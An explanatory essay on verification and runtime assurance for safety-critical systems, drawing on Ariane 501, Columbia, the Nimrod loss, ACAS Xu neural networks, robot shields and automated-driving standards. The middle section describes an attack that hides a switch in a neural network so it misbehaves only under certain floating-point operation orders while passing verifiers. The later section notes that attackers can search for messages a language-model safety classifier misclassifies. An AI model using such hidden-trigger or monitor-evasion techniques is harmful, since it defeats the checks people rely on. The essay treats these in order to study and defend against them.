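Two identical units measured the rocket's position and movement. Their design, and particularly their software, was almost the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The developers had analysed every operation in the code that could cause an error, and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and had reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or far below the level at which they would overflow.

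One of the three depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software stored it as a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 follows a different early trajectory from Ariane 4 and builds up horizontal speed much faster. The project partners knew this but had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

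About 37 seconds into the flight, the backup unit hit the limit and shut itself down, as its specification required. The active unit did the same within a tenth of a second and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the force of the air tore off the boosters, and the self-destruct system fired. Software researchers put the loss at 370 million dollars.

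The calculation that failed had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation sequence and didn't need it. The developers kept it so the two rockets' software would stay common, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

Having two units gave no protection against this kind of fault. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight. The chance of losing both is 1 in a million if the failures are independent, as random hardware faults roughly are, but it is still 1 in 1,000 if the failure comes from a design error in software that both units share. The programme's culture was to plan only for random hardware faults, and its engineers assumed software was correct until someone showed it was faulty. The board recommended assuming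 that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

The tests had the same gap. Engineers tested the unit rigorously under environmental conditions, including some harsher than they expected on Ariane 5, but never ran it through an Ariane 5 countdown and flight. They simulated many complete flights, but with software standing in for the two units. Lions accepts that this can be reasonable if earlier tests have fully covered the missing part, but in this case they had not.

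Experience on Ariane 4 was evidence that the software would work only on trajectories like Ariane 4's. The developers could have written that limit into the specification, where a comparison with Ariane 5's trajectory would have exposed the conflict. They could also have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated flight signals, a test that the board concluded would have revealed the fault.

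### Networks proved robust

An image classifier is *robust* around a picture if no sufficiently small change to that picture changes its answer. Verifiers can prove this for some networks and pictures. The proof is usually about a function f in exact arithmetic, but the deployed program rounds its numbers and so computes a slightly different function, r.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its "holds" is always right about f, and *practically sound* if it is always right about r. It is easy to assume that the first implies the second, especially since many verifiers already allow for rounding. A 32-bit version of the earlier three-number sum is enough to show that it doesn't. In that format, the next number after 2²⁴ is 2²⁴ + 2. Suppose a verifier tracks a lower and an upper bound on each result and always rounds outwards:

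- If it adds in the order 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the first step gives a range from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2, and the final range is 0 to 2.
- If it adds in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, no rounding occurs, and the final range is exactly 1.

Both ranges contain the true answer, 1, so the verifier is theoretically sound either way. But a deployed program that adds in the first order, with ordinary rounding, gets 0. A verifier that used the second order has "proved" a range that excludes the program's output. Doing the proof in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would also give 1. When a computer does many additions in parallel, their order can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound in that setting, although another group has claimed one.

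Kai Jia and Martin Rinard had exploited the gap in 2020 by finding images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had proved it robust for them. As Szász and colleagues describe it, that attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precision. Matching the precision would therefore block it, but not the newer attack, which can exploit the order of operations alone. The newer attack hides a switch in the network that stays off in the exact model and turns on in a chosen computing environment, where the network can then give wrong answers to most inputs. All the verifiers in Szász and colleagues' experiments missed it.

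If a network has no planted fault, the danger depends on the margin. Suppose a verifier proves that a safety score f(x) is at least m everywhere in a region, and the deployed output never differs from f(x) by more than e. Then the deployed score is at least m − e, and the property still holds if m is larger than e. Rounding errors are usually small, so a proof with a comfortable margin will probably carry over to the deployed system. We can't conclude this from a proof without a stated margin, or without a bound on e that covers the real hardware. If an attacker built the network with a planted fault, they can make e as large as they like.

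Another remedy is to verify the program itself. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Edoardo Manino and colleagues tested how well this works by running eight leading software verifiers on 912 short C programs they had written. The programs ranged from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and each had a property to check. The researchers already knew that 450 of the properties held and 462 failed, in some cases because they had tried every possible 32-bit input.

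| Verdict | Average share of cases |
|---|---|
| Correct | 11% |
| Incorrect | 3% |
| No usable verdict | 86% |

The middle row is the most worrying. When these tools did give a definite answer, it was wrong about one time in five, so a developer who reads "holds" as a guarantee is relying on something much weaker than a proof.

SoftSign, one of the simplest functions in the benchmark, shows why the real code matters. Some networks apply this function, x / (1 + |x|), to their internal values. In exact arithmetic, it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. The drop is tiny, but it means the real code lacks a property that can be proved for the mathematical function.

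For now, developers have to choose between two incomplete kinds of proof. Specialised network verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons, but they analyse an idealised version of the network. Software verifiers analyse the real code, but the ones in the benchmark could not reliably check more than a single layer at a time. They are improving, and an earlier version of the benchmark led to large gains between 2023 and 2024. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, since its rounding errors have known bounds. Developers can also search for failures directly on the deployed system, which avoids the mismatch between the idealised network and the real code but cannot prove that no failures exist.

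A robustness proof should be read as applying only to the number format, hardware and order of operations it covers. Even a proof that accounts for all three may cover too little of the system. For example, a collision-avoidance network can satisfy every property checked for its individual advisories and still allow a collision over a whole encounter.

### Does hindsight exaggerate these errors?

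Warnings about fire are easy to spot once you know that an aircraft caught fire. A fairer test is whether someone could have identified the error from the information available before the fire.

Columbia's engineers could have found that Crater's result was unreliable by comparing the foam's volume with that of the largest piece of debris in Crater's calibration tests. The debris's volume was on record, and two days after launch the engineers had estimates of the foam's size and speed that later proved remarkably accurate. Their colleagues knew at the time that they were uneasy, but this sort of unease is easy to overrule. OpenAI overruled similar unease in 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o that some of its testers had thought felt slightly off.

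Crater's warning was about the tiles, but the fatal hole was in a carbon panel, so it is a mistake of hindsight to say that the engineers ignored the right warning. A prediction of no damage would have been just as uninformative about the panel. Little was known in 2003 about how this foam and these panels behave in a collision, so nobody on the ground could have been sure that a panel had broken, though the engineers could have known that their analysis didn't rule it out.

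George Baber, who had led the ministry's Nimrod team, told the inquest that they would not have passed the aircraft as safe if they had known then what they knew now, according to a press report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. BAE Systems responded to the review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", in a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*.

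Both replies have some merit. H73 was one of many open hazards, and it stands out far more now than it did in 2004. Most of the wreckage disappeared, and the review gives only a likely source for the fuel. Its claim that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss is plausible but can't be tested. Still, anyone who read the reports could have seen that a large part of the list was unfinished. The people who signed needed only to notice that, not to pick out H73 or predict a fire.

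Ariane 501 is a more mixed case. The fault was hard to find, and a reviewer could understandably have missed it. The source code gave no reason for leaving three variables unprotected, and Lions says the volume of documentation effectively hid the underlying assumption from outside reviewers, though not deliberately. The missing test was much easier to notice, because a reviewer didn't need to know the code to ask whether anyone had run the guidance unit on the new rocket's trajectory.

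With neural networks, how excusable the mistake was depends on when it was made. Rounding error was known long before neural network verification, but until Jia and Rinard's attack in 2020, researchers had some reason to think it was too small to matter. For a while after that, a developer could reasonably have believed that matching the precision was enough, but that belief has been hard to defend since 2025.

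### Four different mistakes

The bound from the controller example, qb + d, helps to separate these errors. Here q is the unverified share of use, b is the bound on failures in that share, and d is the doubt about whether the proof applies. None of the teams calculated such a bound, but each acted as if q, b or d were smaller than the evidence supported.

| Case | Mistake | Equivalent error in the bound |
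|---|---|---|
| Columbia | Extrapolation | Taking b from small debris and applying it to large debris |
| Nimrod | Treating open items as closed | Setting q to zero |
| Ariane 501 | Reuse in a new setting | Keeping the q that was right for Ariane 4 |
| Verified networks | A proof about a different object | Setting d to zero |

Collecting more of the same evidence would not have corrected any of these errors. A thousand more tests with small debris would have made Crater more precise only where it already worked. Another decade of Ariane 4 launches would have increased the partners' confidence in the software without testing it on Ariane 5's trajectory.

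Some of these errors are also easier for an outsider to detect than others. Anyone who opens the document can see that a hazard list is unfinished. Extrapolation and reuse are harder to spot, because a reviewer has to know the limits of the original evidence, and the developers may never have written them down. A proof about something other than the deployed system is the hardest to catch, because every step can be correct. The reviewer has to check the proof against the hardware and code that will run.

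## Can a system be confined to the inputs on which it has been verified?

Extrapolation and reuse in a new setting both take a system beyond the conditions its evidence covers, so one remedy is to keep it within those conditions. Developers can restrict its operational design domain, for example by setting a speed limit or, as makers of driverless cars do, by limiting the roads and weather in which it operates. Or they can let the system go anywhere and have a fallback take over whenever it leaves the verified region. Researchers have tried both approaches on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, but confinement requires more than a proof.

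ACAS Xu began as a lookup table. Its designers computed a score for each advisory at every point on a grid of possible encounters, and the aircraft would look up its situation and take the advisory with the best score. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer. One current model has 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Researchers therefore trained the 45 networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes, which they do well but imperfectly. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude (nine).

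### What the ten properties cover

In 2017 Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with their verifier, Reluplex. In the table, "intruder" is the engineers' term for the other aircraft. Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network.

| | Situation | What the network must do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Keep the score for "clear of conflict" under a threshold | Held on 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
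| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower | Never score "clear of conflict" as the worst choice | Failed on 35, held on 1 |
| 3 | Intruder close, straight ahead, approaching | Not advise "clear of conflict" | Held on all 42 checked |
| 4 | Intruder close, straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Not advise "clear of conflict" | Held on all 42 checked |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Advise a strong right turn | Held |
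| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away, not ahead | Advise "clear of conflict" | Held |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, last advisory a weak left | Advise "clear of conflict" or another weak left | Failed |
| 9 | Intruder near, last advisory a weak right | Advise a strong left turn | Held |
| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away, not ahead | Advise "clear of conflict" | Held |

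Property 8 failed because of a real fault in the network. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The ten properties have become a standard test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still include them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, allowing about two minutes for each of 186 checks. Reluplex had taken 50 hours to prove property 6 on one network. Even so, Ladner and colleagues describe network verification as an open problem.

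Some of these proofs cover a very small share of the possible inputs. Property 3 applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead, and flying almost directly towards the drone, with both aircraft moving very fast. Those conditions cover about one part in 40 million of a network's input space. The check of Property 7, which covers its network's whole input space, ran out of time.

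A property of a single output also can't show that the aircraft will miss each other. Property 3 requires both aircraft to be flying at more than 950 feet per second, so they close at over 1,900 feet per second and will meet in less than a second. The strongest turn ACAS Xu can advise is 3 degrees per second, which would move the drone about 20 feet sideways in that time. The aircraft will still collide even if the network satisfies the property. Ruling out collisions requires analyzing the whole encounter, because the networks issue a new advisory every second and each advisory changes the situation in which the next is issued.

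### Collisions under ideal conditions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters under favourable assumptions. The sensors were perfect, the drone followed each advisory instantly, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line. Bak and Tran counted an encounter as a collision if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. A real system would have to handle much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

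Their method works backwards from the collision:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells, by position, speed and heading. Their first attempt had 1,267,200.
2. For each cell, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given each advisory the drone might have been following.
3. Round those earlier positions, speeds and headings to a grid, and run the networks on them to see whether they would really have issued that advisory. Discard the positions where they would not.
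4. Repeat for the second before that. If no earlier positions remain, the collision can't happen. If the trail leads back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system first switches on, it can.

The rounding makes this practical because it leaves a finite number of inputs. A computer can run the networks on all of them instead of analyzing what happens in between.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the drone was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the drone was already moving clear of the intruder's path, but the system turned it back into danger. The usual way to judge such a system is to simulate many encounters with and without it and compare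 the number of near-collisions. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

### A speed limit with a proof

In many of these collisions the drone was slow and the intruder fast, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the drone's speed. They proved the version with rounded inputs safe for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision when using the original networks at 964.1 feet per second.

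This simplest form of confinement is nearly useless here. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner cruises. Christensen and colleagues give the top speed in the full ACAS Xu standard as 600 knots, or 1,013 feet per second, so the proof and the standard overlap only between 1,000 and 1,013 feet per second. If the drone's speed sensor could be wrong by 10 feet per second, the operator could rely on the proof only at readings above 1,010.

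The proof also has gaps inside that band. It covers the rounded version, so the developer would have to install the rounding in the real aircraft. Bak and Tran think this could help with certification, because rounding makes a network of any size behave like a large table. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in half a second, so a collision can occur between checks. The method could be extended to cover every instant.

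Limiting the intruder's speed didn't work either. The search found a collision with an intruder flying at only 390.1 feet per second, and a drone can't enforce a speed limit on other aircraft. A few seconds before that collision, the advisory jumped from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At the same moment, the measured angle to the intruder wrapped around from −180 to +180 degrees, which is the same direction but a very different input to the network.

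To test whether the developers could have found a safe speed limit by simulation instead, Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the same number as in the system's original evaluation. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

| | Both aircraft at the same altitude | Altitudes converging |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch of 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest drone speed in any simulated collision (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
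| Drone speed in a collision found by working backwards (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

Random tests can estimate well how often a system fails, but they are poor at locating the edge of the region where it can fail. At an average of 0.07 collisions per batch, about 93% of batches would contain none, and each would correctly suggest that collisions are rare in random encounters. But a developer who used the simulations to choose a minimum speed might have picked 500 feet per second and thought it left a wide margin, even though collisions were possible at nearly twice that speed.

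### Switching to something else

If no simple limit separates the safe encounters from the others, the system can classify each one as it arises. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) fixed the drone's speed at 700 feet per second and the intruder's at 600, and divided the ways an intruder could come within 8,000 feet into 198,764 cells. They calculated forwards from each cell, covering every instant rather than one per second. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states, but for only around 75% of those in which the intruder approached from the left or right.

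The other 9.7% of starting states were undecided, so a collision from them may or may not be possible. Clavière and colleagues suggest that a monitor could recognise these states in flight and switch to a more robust controller. Someone would still have to choose that controller and show that it is safe.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, had a neat answer for ACAS Xu, which is to keep the parts of the original table where the networks go wrong. Their "safety net" works like this:

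1. Treat the table as the definition of correct behaviour.
2. Cut the input space into boxes, using the table's own grid lines. With both aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds, only three quantities vary (the distance, the direction of the intruder, and its heading), which gives 304,000 boxes.
3. For each box, work out every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it, and check that the table could give the same advisory there. A fast, approximate verifier goes first and takes about 15 minutes. Slower, exact verifiers then spend two to three days on the boxes it couldn't settle.
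4. Store the table's entries for every box that fails the check.
5. In flight, check whether the current situation falls in a stored box. If it does, use the table. If not, use the network.

In 87% of the boxes, the table has only one possible advisory, so the network has to give that one. The other boxes lie where the table changes from one advisory to another, and there the network can give any advisory the table might give in that box.

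This design is attractive because an undecided box isn't a safety problem. It is stored with the failures and uses a little memory. Christensen and colleagues report that the stored entries took up less than 0.2 megabytes. If the developer of the controller with 100 cells had a trusted table for it, they could treat their three undecided cells the same way.

The fixed speeds are a much bigger problem. Damour and colleagues set the drone's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414. They argue that this is usually the worst case and that slower aircraft would get similar advisories. That argument allows for exceptions, so it is not a proof, and Bak and Tran's collisions show how much depends on the two speeds. The proof strictly covers only encounters at exactly those speeds, which almost never occur. Covering the full range of speeds would take about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times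 as many. At the same pace, this would take eight to ten months on the same computer, or much less on many computers at once. But each box would also span a range of speeds, so more of them would probably fail.

The safety net also reproduces any mistakes in the table. Damour and colleagues prove that the combined system does what the table does, which includes any encounter the table handles badly. They consider the table trustworthy because aviation authorities have recognised the standard behind it.

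### Grid points and whole boxes

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published the first open-source safety nets. They built them for two simplified systems related to ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They ran each network at every point on the table's grid instead of using a verifier, and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong.

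| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points checked, all networks together | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network was right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both fit easily on the 512-megabyte flight computer, but a full table, at 4 gigabytes or more, would not. The percentages in the second row affect only the size, not the safety. Even with a very inaccurate network, the system would be correct on the grid, but it would have to store more corrections.

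The two simplified systems are much smaller than the real ones. The system for turns fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues warn against reading their totals as an estimate for a certified product. For example, they put the full standard for climbs and descents at about 130 million grid points per network, 32 times as many as they checked. If the networks made errors at the same rate, the stored corrections would grow to about 7 gigabytes. The paper describes a more compact way to store them that would take roughly 450 megabytes, which would just about fit.

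Checking points is simpler than checking boxes, and running the actual network avoids the mismatch between exact and rounded arithmetic, provided that the aircraft's computer gives the same results as the one used for the check. But real encounters don't happen on grid points, so the system moves each one to the nearest point before it picks an advisory. In the system for turns, the points are 9 degrees apart, so the direction to the intruder can be off by 4.5 degrees. If the intruder is 40,000 feet away, that misplaces it by about 3,100 feet, six times the distance that counts as a collision. At 1,000 feet away, the error is only about 80 feet.

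Most of these errors may be harmless, since the system gets another chance every second as the aircraft approach each other, but the guarantee doesn't establish this. It establishes only that the system gives the table's answer for the nearest grid point, whereas the original table blends the scores of neighbouring points. Damour and colleagues' proof applies everywhere inside a box, so it doesn't require rounding. A developer who checks individual points instead would also have to show that the rounded system keeps the aircraft apart. Bak and Tran's backward search addresses this question.

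### Robots that intervene only where the proof stops

Most systems have no trusted table to fall back on. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a more general method. Engineers first use a verifier to divide the input space into a safe region and a possibly unsafe one. In the safe region, the network runs unchecked. Elsewhere, a *shield* checks each action before the system carries it out, and replaces any action that would break a safety rule. The shield is limited to the possibly unsafe region because running it all the time is slow and can disrupt the task.

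*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, June 2026) extended this to robots that use large AI models to interpret camera images and written instructions. Those models are far too big for any verifier, so the researchers split the robot's software in two. The large model turns the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A tiny network with two layers of 32 units then chooses the action based on that list and a few simple sensor readings, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle in 11 directions.

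The verifier only has to analyse the tiny network. It looks for sensor readings at which the network obeys the safety rules whatever the list of numbers contains. As long as the sensors work and the readings lie in the certified region, the robot won't drive into a wall even if the large model completely misreads the instruction.

| Simulated task | Input space certified | Runs with a violation, without and with shield | Success, without and with shield |
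|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% → 0.0% | 73.1% → 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 2.7% → 0.0% | 80.1% → 68.2% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 1.6% → 0.0% | 89.6% → 87.2% |

The shield prevented every violation. With the off-the-shelf model, it replaced only about 1 action in 90, but the robot's success rate fell by 12 percentage points. The replacement action is safe but not guaranteed to help with the task.

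Corsi and colleagues then tested the shield on a physical robot. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it, and reached its goal in 61.1% of runs either way. This is encouraging, but with only 18 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is about 15%. The verifier had left 22.9% of the input space uncertified, but the shield was active in only 7.8% of the robot's steps.

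"Certified" also means something weaker here than in the ACAS Xu studies. The verifier works by sampling. In the simulations, it aimed for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is actually unsafe. That 0.5% is a share of the region's volume, and the robot may not spend its time evenly. Corsi and colleagues give a bound for this:

violation rate ≤ ρ × D × μ

Here ρ is the unsafe share of the certified region, μ is the certified share of the input space, and D is how concentrated the robot's time is (1 if it visits the whole input space evenly, 10 if it spends ten times as long in its most visited areas as it would under an even spread). For the indoor robot with the custom model, an even spread gives a bound of about 0.4%. If D is 10, the bound is about 4%, which is higher than the rate the researchers measured with no shield at all. The certificate's bound therefore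 depends on where the robot spends its time, which a developer would have to measure.

### Getting back in time

Engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which combines a complex, high-performance controller, a simple, verified controller, and a switch that selects between them. The standards body ASTM International has published a practice, F3269, for using runtime assurance in aircraft.

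The hard part is deciding when to switch. Suppose an aircraft must stay above a certain altitude. A monitor that switches only when the aircraft reaches the limit is too late, because a diving aircraft can't level out instantly. An aircraft descending at speed v that pulls up with acceleration a loses v²/2a of height before it levels out. At 300 feet per second and an acceleration of 100 feet per second squared (about three times gravity), that is 450 feet. If the monitor checks only once a second, the aircraft can lose another 300 feet before the pull-up begins. The threshold for switching therefore has to be at least 750 feet above the limit.

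Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, make this calculation in flight for any manoeuvre. Let x be the aircraft's current state, and let φ(s, x) be the state it would reach after s seconds of a fixed backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. The function h is positive or zero when the aircraft is within its limits. The function h_b is positive or zero when it is in a smaller set of states, where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. The aircraft may continue as long as both of these hold:

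h(φ(s, x)) ≥ 0 for every s from 0 to T, and h_b(φ(T, x)) ≥ 0

The test is whether, if the backup took over now, the aircraft would stay within its limits for the next T seconds and end up somewhere it can remain safe. An aircraft well above its minimum altitude can fail this test because it is already too late to pull up.

Some aircraft already use a switch of this kind to avoid hitting the ground. When the system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. A sudden switch is disruptive, so Singletary and colleagues blend the pilot's commands with the backup's, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe region. They tested this on a modified F-16 fighter in fourteen scenarios over five flights. In some, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the system prevented it every time. Fourteen scenarios provide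 little evidence about rare failures, so most of the assurance comes from the mathematics, which depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft flies.

### When confinement works

These cases suggest a version of the earlier bound for a system with a monitor and a fallback. As before, q is the share of use outside the verified region and d is the chance that the proof doesn't apply. A system that strays outside the region can now fail in three ways: the monitor misses it (with probability m), the switch comes too late (t), or the fallback itself fails (f). Adding these up gives

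failure probability ≤ d + q(m + t + f)

If the monitor also raises false alarms inside the verified region, the share of use they affect, multiplied by f, must be added. For the controller with 100 cells, q was 0.03. With m, t and f at 1 in 10,000 each, the second term is 0.000009, about a tenth of the figure from the 1,000 clean trials. But confinement does not reduce d.

Each of the three new terms corresponds to a condition that has to hold for confinement to work, and q adds a fourth.

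**The system can measure whether it is inside the region.** This is easy if the region is a set of boxes in three or five numbers. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) uses an even simpler shape. It proves 177 regions of an ACAS Xu network, each consisting of all inputs within a set distance of a central point, so a guard only has to calculate a distance. The paper points out that such proofs are conditional, and that something has to watch for inputs outside the regions and trigger a safe response. The guard also has to allow for sensor errors and check that the proof's assumptions hold. Bak and Tran's proof assumes that both aircraft keep a constant speed and the intruder flies straight. A drone can detect an intruder turning only after the encounter has left the region.

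**The fallback has its own assurance.** A safety net falls back on the approved table, and the F-16 falls back on a manoeuvre that ends in level flight. If the fallback is another untested network, f is unknown and the bound is useless. The fallback also has to be safe from any state in which the main system might leave it, which is a stronger requirement than being safe in general.

**There is enough time to switch.** The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed, so the main system's permitted operating region is always somewhat smaller than the region where nothing has gone wrong yet.

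**The region that remains is useful.** A proof that covers only drones flying at 680 miles per hour meets the other conditions fairly well, but it is of little use because almost no drones fly that fast. If q is large, the fallback handles most inputs, and the developer may as well deploy the fallback alone.

Developers can easily misjudge the last condition if they look at the share of the input space instead of the share of use, so they should measure q in real operation before they rely on it.

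### Open-ended text

A language model that accepts any text meets few of these conditions. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 pieces each. The size of the input space does not by itself rule out verification, though. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a modest colour photograph has 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible values, and verifiers can still prove things about small regions around particular photographs.

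The deeper difficulty is that nobody knows how to draw the region for a language model. In ACAS Xu, encounters with similar numbers are similar encounters, so it makes sense to verify a box. With messages, changing one word can reverse a request, and the same request can be made in entirely different words. A developer might want to confine a model to "harmless questions about chemistry", but that describes meaning, which no sensor measures. Training a second model to classify messages may well be worthwhile. However, that classifier is itself an unverified network, so m is an estimate from tests, and an attacker can search for messages it gets wrong.

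A language model also has hardly any verified inputs to which it could be confined. A developer could create a verified set by accepting only a fixed list of questions and checking every answer in advance. This would be sound, but it would turn the model into a lookup table, without the flexibility that people use it for.

The other two conditions are easier for a chatbot to meet. It can hold back an answer until a check has finished, so there is time to switch. Refusing to answer is a simple fallback and usually a safe one, although not for somebody who needs urgent medical advice. An AI agent that acts on its own is harder to protect. If it stops halfway through moving a company's files, the result may be worse than if it had never started.

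Corsi and colleagues' robots also accept open-ended text, but confinement works for them because the safety rule concerns distances to obstacles, which the robot can measure whatever the instruction was. Developers of AI agents could use the same idea for some risks. For example, a few lines of ordinary software can stop an agent from spending more than $100 without approval, however strange its reasoning. This approach fails when the rule itself depends on meaning. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass near the edge of a table. They can't verify that the robot follows this rule because it can't identify a glass from its distance sensors. A language model's rule against helping someone build a weapon also depends on meaning.

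## How are untested conditions treated as hazards in automated driving?

Developers have proved a driverless car safe on hardly any of its possible inputs. Its cameras and laser scanners feed large neural networks, and whether it should enter a lane can depend on what a row of cones means. Developers therefore confine the car to conditions in which it has tested well and treat all other conditions as hazards, assuming that it will fail there until evidence shows otherwise.

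The main international standard for this work is ISO 21448 (2022), which covers the *safety of the intended functionality*. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor, while ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design isn't good enough. For example, a working camera may fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers call the low sun a *triggering condition*.

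### Known and unknown scenarios

Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether the car behaves safely in them.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car has shown that it can cope | Engineers must fix, exclude or accept it |
| Unknown | Harmless, though nobody has checked | The car will fail, and nobody expects it |

Engineers shrink the known unsafe group by improving the car or narrowing its operational design domain (ODD). They shrink the unknown unsafe group by using long test drives and randomised simulation to find unexpected scenarios, which they can then address as known ones. Neither group becomes empty, so they also have to estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a preset limit. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists the standard's activities, which include checking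 after release whether that estimate was accurate.

A common limit is that the car should be no riskier than a competent human driver. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains how engineers divide such a limit into measurable targets for each class of scenario. This is difficult. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO 21448 as vague about how to turn a limit for the whole vehicle into a requirement for a component such as the pedestrian detector.

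Nobody can list every situation on a road the way the engineers could list the controller's 100 cells, so the unverified share of use, q, is itself a guess.

Two other standards add requirements about gaps. UL 4600, first issued in 2020, requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to write a safety case. Its main author, the Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman, filled it with prompts about things developers tend to forget. The developer has to address each relevant prompt or justify leaving it out, explain how the car will respond if it is outside its ODD, and keep checking the safety case against experience on the road. UL 4600 does not set an acceptable level of risk. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It requires developers to define the inputs a component should handle, look for parts of that range that are poorly represented in their training and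 test data, and continue monitoring after release.

### One hazard, worked through

Suppose a driverless taxi company notices that almost none of its test data come from heavy rain at night. The company knows about this condition but doesn't know how safely its cars drive in it. All the figures in this example are invented, except the human crash rate.

1. **Assume failure.** In heavy rain at night, the car is assumed to miss every pedestrian who steps in front of it.
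2. **Estimate exposure.** The fleet drives 50 million miles a year, 1% of them in heavy rain at night. A pedestrian steps out once every 5,000 miles, which makes 100 encounters a year.
3. **Estimate severity.** At normal speeds, one collision in ten kills or seriously injures somebody. The assumed harm is therefore 10 serious crashes a year.
4. **Set a limit.** Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, puts the human rate in its service areas at 0.23 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or 0.115 over these 500,000 miles. Other things can also go wrong on a wet night, so the engineers allow this hazard a tenth of that, 0.0115 a year.

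The assumed harm is almost 900 times the limit, so the company can't accept it. To keep driving normally in the rain, the company has to show that its car misses at most 0.115% of pedestrians. By the rule of three, that takes about 2,600 trials with dummies on a wet test track without a miss, and perhaps another 2,600 after a major software change.

Excluding wet nights would remove only 1% of the company's miles, but some cars will already be on the road when the rain starts. If 5% of the wet-night miles remain, the fleet still has five encounters a year. Assuming failure, these would lead to 0.5 serious crashes a year, more than 40 times the limit.

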